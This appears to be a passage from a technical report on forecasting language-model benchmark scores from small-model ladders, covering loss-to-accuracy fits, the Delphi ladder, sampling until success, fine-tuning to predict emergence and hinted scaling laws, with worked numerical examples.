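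These are smooth relations between one loss and another. Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge followed the fitted curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance, so the result cannot be used to predict when a model's accuracy will begin to exceed chance.

In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on this correspondence to compare model designs and recommend checking it each time. Their check compared transformers that rescale their internal values before each block of computation with transformers that do so afterwards. On several tasks, including ARC Easy, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs. They had to choose tasks on which models of at most 134 million parameters already show some ability. The check therefore supports using loss to choose between two designs, but gives much less support for forecasting a skill that neither design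 has yet.

### Why different data breaks the correspondence

Loss is an average, and two models can reach the same average in different ways. Suppose a validation text is 95% ordinary prose and 5% mathematics. A model trained on little mathematics has a loss of 2.00 on the prose and 2.05 on the mathematics. Another, trained on a lot of mathematics, has losses of 2.05 and 1.10. Both average 2.0025, but the second is far better at mathematics. If the two had trained on the same mixture, their losses on prose and mathematics would have fallen together, and they would probably not have differed in this way. ZGCM-1 and the largest Delphi model are a plausible real example, since their predicted losses are nearly equal but their GSM8K scores differ by 31 points.

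In experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, even removing duplicates from the training text moved the curve slightly. Lourie and colleagues accordingly limit their method to research that changes the model but not the data. This is a serious restriction, because better data is one of the main ways laboratories improve their models. Many laboratories also change the data mixture partway through a run, so a curve of accuracy against loss from the first trillion tokens may no longer apply once mid-training begins.

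### The two-step forecast

Forecasters can reduce the problem with a two-step forecast that uses the loss on the benchmark's own answers instead of the loss on general text. This task loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct answers, often with each value divided by the answer's length.

1. Train a ladder of small models. Record the parameters N, tokens D and task loss of each, and fit L_task = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.
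2. Record each model's accuracy as well, and fit an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid: accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k(L_task − L₀))).
3. Put the N and D of the planned run into the first formula, and put the loss that comes out into the second.

In the sigmoid, b is the accuracy at high loss, normally the chance level, and b + a is the curve's upper limit. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets how steep the rise is.

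An invented example shows where the method is weak. The first fit gives L_task = 0.5 + 150/N^0.3 + 400/D^0.3 on a four-option test. The table converts the resulting losses to accuracy with two sigmoids, both rising from 25% to 95%. The steep one has k = 8 and L₀ = 0.9, and the shallow one has k = 4.23 and L₀ = 0.7.

| Parameters | Tokens | Task loss | Accuracy, steep sigmoid | Accuracy, shallow sigmoid |
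|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.75 | 25.1% | 25.8% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.12 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 0.95 | 53% | 43% |
| 30 billion | 600 billion | 0.73 | 81% | 58% |

A laboratory whose ladder of small models stopped at 1 billion parameters could not tell the two sigmoids apart, because they differ there by only 0.7 points, which is within the noise on most tests. Even with a perfect loss forecast, it could predict either 81% or 58% for the large model. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters would be enough to distinguish the two curves.

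An error in the loss forecast matters less. On the steep sigmoid, a loss error of 0.03 changes predicted accuracy by about 4 points in the middle of the rise, less than 3 points at the large model's loss, and almost nothing on the plateau.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested a version that uses loss on general text. They built a set of 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three different collections. Their loss law uses compute C and the number of tokens per parameter, M = D/N:

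L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

This is the usual law rewritten, with the assumption that the exponents for parameters and tokens are equal. At a fixed M, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute, and changing M moves the whole curve up or down. They then related the average error rate on a set of benchmarks to the loss:

Err(L) = ε − k × exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate at very high loss, and k and γ are fitted. Unlike a sigmoid, this curve does not level off at high accuracy, though that hardly matters for models that are still weak.

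Gadre's team forecast the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens to within 1 percentage point. They fitted both formulas to much smaller runs, which together used about a twentieth of the target's compute. Predicting loss alone took even less compute, since five runs totaling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs were enough to extrapolate to a run with 300 times as much.

The 1-point error is for an average over 17 tasks, where errors on single tasks partly cancel. If each of the 17 forecasts were off by about 4 points, independently and in either direction, the average would typically be off by only about 1 point. Gadre and colleagues acknowledge that individual tasks can be hard to predict. They also selected the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance. Their result is good evidence that a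 laboratory can forecast average performance on tasks where small models already beat chance, but it doesn't cover tasks with a late onset.

### Delphi's forecasts

The Delphi ladder is a stricter test because its makers recorded their loss forecast for the largest run in advance. Will Held and the Marin community released the ladder in 2026 to show how far a single well-controlled recipe can be extrapolated.

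Given a compute budget, the recipe specifies every training choice. According to Marin, every model uses the same transformer design and the same mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. The learning rate rises over the first 10% of the run and falls to zero over the last 20%. The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, keeps the overall size of each weight matrix at its starting value, so no separate setting for shrinking the weights has to be tuned. The recipe also lowers the learning rate for longer runs, multiplying it by (2.5 billion / D)^0.3, where D is the number of training tokens. For the largest model, trained on 628 billion tokens, this factor alone reduces the rate to about a fifth. These rules matter because the ladder's slope would be misleading if some models were better tuned than others.

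Marin first trained 81 models at seven compute budgets, nominally from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Models with the same budget differ in how they divide it between model size and training data. At 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, one model has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens. A model with about 1.4 billion parameters and 35 billion tokens would use the same compute, and would be close to the largest run's ratio of 25 tokens per parameter. Marin compares the losses at each budget to find the best division, then extrapolates the trend in the best losses.

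Marin's *About Delphi* reports a test of the forecasts on seven further runs: three seeds at 10²¹ FLOPs, three at 10²², and one at 10²³. The forecast for the largest run, a model with 25 billion parameters, came within 0.2% of its final loss, or about 0.004 for a loss of about 2.

Marin describes this as a forecast made with 300 times less compute than the run itself. That factor matches the largest budget used for any one of the 81 runs, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) likewise describes Delphi as a test of extrapolation to 300 times the compute used for fitting. The 81 runs together must have used much more than 1/300 of the largest run's compute. If Marin spread them evenly over the seven budgets, those at the top budget alone used about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which is still only 3.5% of the largest run's compute.

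The 0.2% also seems to have been partly luck. Li and Liu (2026) calculated in *Meta Models* that the Delphi team's forecasts for all seven test runs missed by 0.018 on average. If both figures refer to the same loss, the forecasts for the six smaller runs were worse on average than the forecast for the largest. The team's forecasts were still far better than a standard fit of the Hoffmann formula to the same 81 runs, which missed by 0.149.

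Marin has since made public forecasts for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only part of the network for each token. The team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a 129-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ FLOPs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported that the actual loss was lower, which is still a forecasting error. The official forecast for a 535-billion-parameter model was based on only four smaller runs. Li and Liu compared it with 14 checkpoints from roughly the first seventh of training and found an average error of 0.058, around 2.5% of the loss. Not every ladder, therefore, can be expected to forecast as accurately as Delphi.

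Marin modified the two-step forecast for MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The first step extrapolates soft metrics across the Delphi models, namely the log-probability of each option for MMLU and the error per byte of text for HumanEval and GSM8K. Delphi's hard scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOPs, so the models used for fitting provide no data on where the second step's sigmoid rises. Marin therefore fitted the sigmoid to models from outside the suite, many of which already do well on these tests.

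This solves the problem of the indistinguishable sigmoids, but it requires the strong assumption that a Delphi model will be as accurate as an outside model with the same soft score. The assumption may fail in two ways. First, outside models may have had more practice with the test format, in which case the forecast for Delphi would be too high. Second, much of a written GSM8K solution is ordinary wording, so a model can reduce its average error on the text without getting better at arithmetic.

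Marin's 0.2% error applies only to the loss, and its model cards give no error for the three benchmarks. The standard extrapolation by van Adrichem's team predicted only about half of the largest model's actual GSM8K score. This result is indirect evidence about Marin's forecast, but it shows that a benchmark score can be hard to predict even when the same recipe's loss is very predictable.

The forecasts for Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, and an earlier ladder by Bhagia and colleagues (2024) also used task-specific loss as an intermediate step. Both could fit their second step with some models already above chance, which is easier.

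### Fitting accuracy directly to compute

A forecaster can also fit accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, published in December 2025, takes this approach with models of up to 17 billion parameters, up to 350 billion training tokens and two data mixtures. Using a single fit avoids the risk that errors in predicting loss will grow when loss is used to predict accuracy.

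A simple law of this kind uses the score after correction for guessing, q, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect score:

−ln(q) = A / C^α

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs scores 32.5% on a four-option test and one trained with 10²¹ FLOPs scores 43.8%. Corrected for guessing, their scores (q) are 0.10 and 0.25, so −ln(q) falls from 2.30 to 1.39, or to 60% of its earlier value. If it falls to 60% again with each further tenfold increase in compute, the forecast test score is about 58% at 10²² FLOPs and 70% at 10²³.

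The method needs scores above chance because q is zero at chance, and zero has no logarithm. When a score is only slightly above chance, a small error in it causes a large error in the forecast. If the test in the example had 1,172 questions, like ARC Challenge, the first score would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Changing the score by that amount in either direction would change the forecast for 10²³ FLOPs to 67% or 74%. A first score nearer to 25% would make the forecast much less certain.

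Scores above chance can still be too flat for a direct forecast. Delphi's smaller models scored slightly above zero on GSM8K but showed no upward trend, so a direct fit would have predicted almost no improvement at 10²³ FLOPs. The direct method also needs its own ladder of models, because the same compute can give different results with different data and recipes. A two-step forecast can use outside models to fit its sigmoid.

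Learned predictors, which infer the outcome of a run from the records of many others, can forecast accuracy without a fixed formula. Li and Liu gave one the records of models with at most 530 million parameters and had it predict the average accuracy of larger models on ten benchmarks. It was off by 0.8 points for models with 750 million parameters and by 2.5 points for models with 1 billion. Nearly all of the error at 1 billion was in one direction. Although these models were less than twice the size of the largest ones in the records, the predictions were too low by 2.4 points on average. Most of the 1-billion-parameter models scored higher than any in the original set of final scores.

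### How often the fits hold

Gadre's average of 17 tasks looks much less representative given the results for all 46. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined those results and sorted the tasks by how accuracy changed with validation loss. They counted a task as predictable if accuracy improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential in Gadre's formula. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met both conditions, and the other 28 fell into five groups.

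| Pattern | How accuracy changes as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with large scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply |

This 39%, which forecasters often cite, is a share of the tasks in one set of experiments, not the share of forecasts that succeeded. A task that fits a straight line in these data could still depart from it in a larger model. A breakthrough task may follow a sigmoid well, in which case a two-step forecast could succeed if it used data from both sides of the rise. Noisy tasks might look regular if they had more questions.

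The models were also small. None exceeded 6.9 billion parameters and most had fewer than half a billion, so a task that showed no trend may have been too hard for all of them. Larger models would probably change the figure in both directions, because some tasks would start to improve while others would level off near their maximum. The count tests the assumption that falling loss on general text will bring a smooth gain on any given benchmark. That assumption was wrong for most of these tasks, all of which come from an established collection. The count does not test methods that use task loss.

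Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training sets. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection that includes code. They measured loss on C4 and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

| Benchmark | At equal loss on C4 | At equal loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both training sets give the same accuracy | C4 gives higher accuracy |
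| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama gives higher accuracy | C4 gives higher accuracy |

Both columns use the same models and benchmark scores, and differ only in the loss used to match the models. A likely reason for the reversal is that C4 contains little code, so a model trained on it must be larger or train for longer to predict code as well as a RedPajama model does. By then it is also better at English. A laboratory that chose its training data from one of these graphs could make the wrong choice, although the reversal doesn't mean that the benchmark scores are unstable.

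The last comparison by Lourie's team is between experimental setups. Ten of the tasks also appear in DataDecide, a separate set of models trained on various collections. For three of these tasks, the trends differ clearly between Gadre's models and DataDecide's, even when both were trained on C4 and loss was measured on C4. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's models but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. The two projects used different numbers of answer options for that test, which may partly explain the difference. MMLU accuracy improved in both, but with very different amounts of noise. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in DataDecide only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. Accuracy rose across the wider range that Gadre's models covered.

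The BoolQ case suggests that spreading the ladder over a wider range of losses before concluding that a task has no trend could remedy some of the failures. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties. For now, a laboratory has to test each benchmark on its own ladder, with its own data and prompts, and hold back the largest model to see whether the fit predicts its score. This check is not possible when every model in the ladder still scores at chance.

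## Forecasting a capability that no available model yet shows

If every model in a ladder scores at chance, accuracy gives almost no information about the shape of the curve. Suppose a laboratory describes accuracy on a free-form test as a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, and its models of up to 10²¹ FLOPs answer almost no questions correctly. All three of these curves fit such scores.

| Steepness | Compute at which accuracy reaches 50% | Accuracy at 10²⁰ FLOPs | Accuracy at 10²¹ | Accuracy at 10²³ |
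|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10²² FLOPs | 0.005% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 2 | 10²⁴ FLOPs | 0.03% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 10²⁵ FLOPs | 0.06% | 0.2% | 5% |

On 256 questions, the curves predict between 0.6 and 1.7 correct answers at 10²¹ FLOPs. One round of testing can't distinguish the curves, yet their forecasts for 10²³ FLOPs range from 5% to 99%.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the results of the two smallest of six Qwen2.5 models on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They then extended the curve to the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The curve predicted a score of almost 100%, but the model scored 12%.

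The forecast probably missed by this much because the fit used too few attempts, ten at each of 60 problems. For another experiment, the team sampled the same two small models 4,096 times per problem and measured accuracies of 0.18% and 0.67%. At those rates, 600 attempts yield about one correct answer from the smaller model and four from the other. If the smaller model gets none by chance, the best-fitting sigmoid becomes arbitrarily steep. A sigmoid through the two more precise measurements would predict roughly 20% for the largest model, much closer to its actual accuracy.

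Direct fits usually avoid the problem by leaving out weak models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* fits only runs that score at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied too much. Its forecasts for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute missed by an average of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks. But if no model has reached that 5-point threshold, the method has no data to fit.

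A soft metric alone does not solve this, because the second step of a two-step forecast still needs some accuracies above chance. When van Adrichem's team fitted both steps only to small Delphi models, the forecast stayed close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points.

Forecasters therefore need a measurement that reveals differences between weak models before their ordinary scores do. Researchers have obtained such measurements by sampling far more answers, fine-tuning the models on the task, or showing them part of the solution.

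### Sampling until the model succeeds

If a tester samples only one answer, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts looks the same as one that never solves it. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures such low success rates with a procedure called PassUntil. For each question, a program samples and checks answers until r have passed, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The program stops after a set maximum, such as 100,000 attempts.

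To extrapolate, they assumed that a model's loss on every token of a correct answer falls towards zero as the same power of its parameter count N. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives a success rate of

P ≈ exp(−c/N^α)

so log(−log P) plotted against log N is a straight line. The constant c reflects the difficulty of the task, and α the speed of improvement.

Hu and colleagues tested this on two series of models, one trained on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used results from models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast those of a model with 2.4 billion. They first fitted one line for the whole test, then a separate line for each question. For questions with too few passes, they estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the reference answer.

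| Test and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast, one line | Forecast, a line per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is in the first row, where the forecast was off by 0.05% of the true value, but the forecast in the last row was 19% too high. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way. Each model had 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. The largest model still almost always failed on two of the tests. The results are good evidence that models improve steadily while their ordinary scores are zero, but they don't show that the trend continues up to scores at which a skill is useful.

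Extending a straight line from small models to larger ones clearly fails on some tasks. Hu's team tested models on eight tasks that require learning a deliberately unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, improvement sped up with model size, so a line through the small models would have underestimated the performance of larger ones. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

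Multi-step reasoning cannot explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if every step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits progress and the curve slows down. They suggest that a model has several internal routes to an answer, and that a route that starts badly but improves quickly takes over once the model reaches some size. A two-route curve fit better, but it has twice as many parameters. If the explanation is right, small models would show little sign of the route that larger models rely on.

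Testers can also fix the number of attempts in advance. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured pass@k on 128 GSM8K problems for Pythia checkpoints, with k up to 10,000. For each k they fitted

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where C is training compute and E₀ is the part that compute can't remove. With one attempt, E₀ came out at about 2, which would cap accuracy at e⁻², or 14%, however large the model. With 100 attempts it was practically zero, so the cap disappeared.

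They then forecast the performance of the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, from checkpoints that used less compute. At k = 1 and k = 100, the forecast became reliable only once the fit included a checkpoint with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. At k = 10,000, it needed about a thirtieth. More attempts gave a cleaner law but did not allow reliable forecasts from checkpoints with a smaller share of the target's compute.

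*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* puts both variables in one formula for HumanEval, where Q is pass@k:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts grow with model size. The law's predictions for held-out runs and values of k were off by 2.8 points on average.

Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess correctly. GSM8K answers are often small whole numbers, so a model that wrote such numbers at random could get many problems right within 10,000 attempts without doing any arithmetic. Hu's team removed films with common words as titles from Emoji Movie for this reason. Their method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing already gives a score of 25%.

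Pass@k can rank models differently from ordinary accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the two rankings for seven weak models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.62 with five attempts per question and 0.05 with fifty.

Cost is the other limit. A model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. This is affordable for short answers even when p is one in 100,000, but not for long tasks. Van Adrichem's team estimated that a single attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs $3,000 to $5,000. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the first success would cost $3 million to $5 million on average.

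### Fine-tuning on growing amounts of data

A small amount of training on a task can make the capability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) measured how the point of emergence shifts with the amount of this training, then extrapolated to estimate where it would be with none.

1. Collect checkpoints that still score near chance, and record the pre-training loss L of each.
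2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on random subsets of the task's training examples, and test them. D is the number of examples in a subset.
3. Fit two formulas together to all the scores: accuracy = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), and E(D) = E₀ + k × (log D)^α.
4. Set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt, and calculate E(D).

In the first formula, accuracy stays at B until the loss falls to E(D), then rises in a straight line with slope A. In the second, E₀, k and α describe how the onset moves as D grows. Step 4 gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

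The checkpoints can come from a single run, since models of different sizes with equal loss had similar scores even after fine-tuning. The method therefore needs many fine-tuning runs but no new pre-training. Subsets of a few hundred examples were often the most useful, because they are closest to the case being forecast.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true onsets. On all four benchmarks, the forecast loss at onset was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed later checkpoints from the fit to see how early they could have made a successful forecast. On MMLU, the first model past the onset had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in the earliest successful forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

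A tolerance of 0.1 is generous. With Besiroglu's constants, reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 5.5 times as much compute if model size and data are scaled in the best proportion. This is only a guide, because OpenLLaMA's losses come from different text, but it suggests that a forecast could count as successful while misplacing the onset by more than the method's lead. However, several of the forecasts that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints had errors well below 0.1.

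Nobody knows exactly why fine-tuning moves the onset. Snell et al. leave open whether it speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability the model already has. For MMLU, the second explanation seems more likely, because practice with the question format alone can move the onset.

The method has already proved useful for comparing training datasets. The two versions of OpenLLaMA differ only in their training text, and the second version's MMLU score began to rise at a higher loss, measured on the same test text for both. Snell and colleagues predicted this order from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone. A laboratory could use such a comparison to choose between datasets without training a large model on each.

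They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved 0.04% of the problems at 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.16% at 70 billion. After fine-tuning all three models, they predicted an onset at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast, because that would require a larger model trained on the same data.

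The 2025 paper *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applies the idea to SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B raised the success rate from 5% to as much as 44%. The fitted law explained 95% of the variation in Llama's scores and 99% in Qwen's. The law therefore describes the fine-tuned models well, but describing them is much easier than forecasting the performance of a larger model.

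### Hints of adjustable size

Two models that both score zero may still differ in how much help they need to solve a problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues base their hinted scaling laws on this difference. They give every model the same kind of help in varying amounts, measured by a hint level H, where H = 0 is the ordinary test.

| Method | Help given at level H | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
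| Truncation | The first part of a correct solution, up to a fraction H of it | Reference solutions |
| Masking | The whole solution, with a random fraction 1 − H of its words hidden | Reference solutions |
| Logit mixing | A stronger model's influence on every token | A stronger "teacher" model that uses the same tokens, and access to both models' internal scores |

For truncation and masking, the team removed the final answer from the solution, so that a model could not simply copy it.

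Logits are the raw scores that a model computes for all possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Logit mixing adds the two models' logits, with the teacher's multiplied by H:

s = z_model + H × z_teacher

The program samples a token according to s, adds it to the text given to both models, and repeats. Suppose the tested model assigns a probability of 10% to the right token and 90% to a wrong one, while the teacher assigns 90% to the right token and 10% to the wrong one. With plain sampling, the program picks the right token 10% of the time at H = 0, 25% at H = 0.5, 50% at H = 1 and 90% at H = 2.

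For Delphi, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its prompt presented the reference solution as the teacher's own earlier answer and asked for another way to solve the problem.

Accuracy rose smoothly with H under all three methods. Without help, no Delphi model below 10²² FLOPs scored more than about 2% on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7%. Truncation helped weak models less. Below 10²² FLOPs, no model exceeded 12% even with the whole solution in its prompt.

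The team then fitted one formula to the scores of all the small models at all hint levels:

accuracy(C, H) = max(F, l + (u − l) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the parameter count for model families without a compute ladder, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the standard sigmoid.

| Parameter | Role |
|---|---|
| β₁ | The effect of a tenfold increase in scale |
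| β₂ | The effect of one more unit of hint |
| β₃ | The position of the rise; a lower value moves it to larger models |
| u | The accuracy that the sigmoid approaches with enough scale or help |
| l | The accuracy that the sigmoid approaches with very little of either |
| F | A floor that keeps accuracy flat until the sigmoid rises above it |

To illustrate how the formula turns hinted scores into a forecast, suppose we use the invented values β₁ = 2, β₂ = 6, β₃ = −47, u = 1, l = 0 and F = 0.

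| Training compute | H = 0 | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 10²⁰ FLOPs | 0.09% | 2% | 27% |
| 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.7% | 12% | 73% |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 27% | 88% | 99% |

A forecaster who has only the first three models can estimate the parameters from their scores. The H = 0 column shows almost nothing, but the H = 1 column shows how quickly accuracy rises with compute, and each row shows how quickly it rises with help. Setting C = 23 and H = 0 then gives a forecast of 27%. In this example, a full hint raises accuracy as much as a thousandfold increase in compute, since 10^(β₂/β₁) = 10³.

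The forecast assumes that compute has the same effect, β₁, with and without a hint. If so, all combinations of scale and hint that give the same accuracy lie on a straight line, and the lines for different accuracies are parallel. With logit mixing on Delphi, the lines were nearly parallel. With masking, they bent among the smallest models, which supply the data for a long-range forecast.

Some kinds of hints do not improve forecasts. As a control, van Adrichem's team considered a test that supplies the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try. Every model that scores zero alone then scores exactly H, so the hinted scores can't distinguish these models. More generally, the team proved that hints cannot improve any forecast if a model's hinted score depends only on H and its unhinted score. To be useful, a hint must help better models more, even when all of them fail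 without it.

### How well the hinted forecasts did

On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were too high, so van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two. They used the same average for the families of released models, and used logit mixing mainly on Delphi.

| Forecast | Error of the standard fit | Error of the hinted fit |
|---|---|---|
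| Qwen2.5 32B on AIME, from the two smallest models | 88.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Delphi at 10²³ FLOPs on GSM8K, from models of at most 10²⁰ (logit mixing) | 13 points | Within 3 points |
| Median over families on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam | 21 points | 4.3 points |

The averaged forecast was closer than the standard fit in 17 of 19 comparisons. This is a large improvement, but the averaging works only when the two errors have opposite signs, which the method does not guarantee.

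The Delphi result is the most impressive, because the target used a thousand times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. Forecasts from nine different sets of small models missed by 3.3 points on average and 6.6 at worst, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of models.

Those forecasts averaged the scores of several seeds at each compute budget. When the team used only the original seed for each budget, the mean error rose to 10.2 points. This fits the evidence that small runs that differ only in their seed can acquire a skill at different times. One early or late run tilts the fitted curve, and extrapolation magnifies the tilt. Running three seeds at every budget up to 10²⁰ FLOPs takes less than 3% of the compute of the largest run. The largest model had only one seed, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from random variation in that model's score.

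Logit mixing can also rank models in the wrong order. With Qwen2.5 on AIME, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones at intermediate hint levels because small models tend to have flatter logits, which a teacher overrides more easily. At H = 1, on steps where the teacher and the tested model preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37% with the 7-billion-parameter one, so the same H was a bigger hint for the weaker model. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match the tested model's mostly corrected the order and cut the forecast error for the largest model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The team chose this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

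### Coding agents and tool use

Hints can also make long tasks measurable. A coding agent has to read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, and a base model usually fails because it can't issue the commands in the required form. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) started base models near the end of the task. They took successful runs by stronger models, reran the project's tests after every change to the code, and found the first step at which the tests passed. Each base model received the record up to that step and had 16 attempts to finish the task.

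Across ten base models, the results had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the scores of the post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of SWE-bench problems. Only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. HumanEval, which uses short, self-contained functions, had a correlation of −0.39. The method is therefore promising for choosing which base model to post-train. However, it predicts only how models will rank, not what they will score or how much more pre-training a failing model needs.

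Another approach is to test models on other tasks instead of the target task. In *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (AAAI 2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues looked for ordinary benchmarks whose early scores predict how well a model will later use software tools. They started with 42 benchmarks and preferred those that correlated with tool use across 34 existing models. They also preferred benchmarks on which the choice of training data changed scores more than random variation did. They then used a weighted average of the chosen benchmarks' scores to rank six training set-ups, which combined three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules.

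The team measured actual tool use after fine-tuning the finished models. At the end of pre-training, the proxy score put at most two of the 15 pairs of set-ups in the wrong order on each of two tool-use tests. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it failed to order only three pairs at 0.5 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the way through pre-training. Those pairs were tied because the two learning-rate schedules had not yet diverged. Ranking by validation perplexity produced eight or nine errors. But the comparison involves only six set-ups, whose final scores on the main tool-use test differed by about 3 points. It shows that early scores can help a laboratory choose its data, but it does not show when tool use will emerge.

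### Solutions, hindsight and missing failures

The methods differ greatly in how far ahead researchers have tested them.

| Method | What it needs | Furthest successful test |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling until success | An automatic check | 2.6 times the compute |
| Pass rates at k attempts | An automatic check | About 100 times |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task | 4.3 times |
| Hints by logit mixing | Solutions and a stronger teacher | 1,000 times |

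The distances are only roughly comparable because each team defined success differently. The team that forecast furthest ahead also had the most help, including a stronger teacher model. A laboratory training the world's strongest model would have no such teacher and would have to rely on masking and truncation.

Even those need correct solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write most of the AIME solutions and GPT-5.5 to write those for Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 176 of the exam's 2,500 questions, partly because they required questions that GPT-5.5 could solve. The forecasts were therefore about weak models acquiring abilities that stronger models already had. People would have to write the solutions for a task that no model can do, and research problems may have no known solutions. Fine-tuning has a similar requirement, and proxy tasks require existing models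 that already show the skill, because the weights come from those models.

Nearly all the tests were also retrospective. Hu and colleagues say they made their HumanEval forecast before the large model's training began, but most of the other targets already existed. Researchers who can see the answer may unintentionally adjust a method until it works, for example by adding seeds, changing the formula or rescaling a teacher. A forecaster facing a new model would not know which of these changes to make.

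The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Larger models had already succeeded on all four of Snell's test benchmarks. Van Adrichem's team left out of their main comparison any model family that scored zero on a benchmark at every size, because forecasting more zeros seemed trivial. That forecast is trivial only in hindsight, since a forecaster with a few small models at zero doesn't know whether larger ones will also score zero. On cases selected this way, a method that always predicted a rise would never produce a false alarm.

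In some model families, benchmark scores stay flat as the models get larger. The six Qwen2.5 models all score between 2.1% and 3.2% on the selected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the largest does worse than four of the five smaller ones. To estimate how often a predicted rise fails to appear, researchers would need to collect many such cases and record their forecasts before testing the larger models.

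## Warning signs inside a single run

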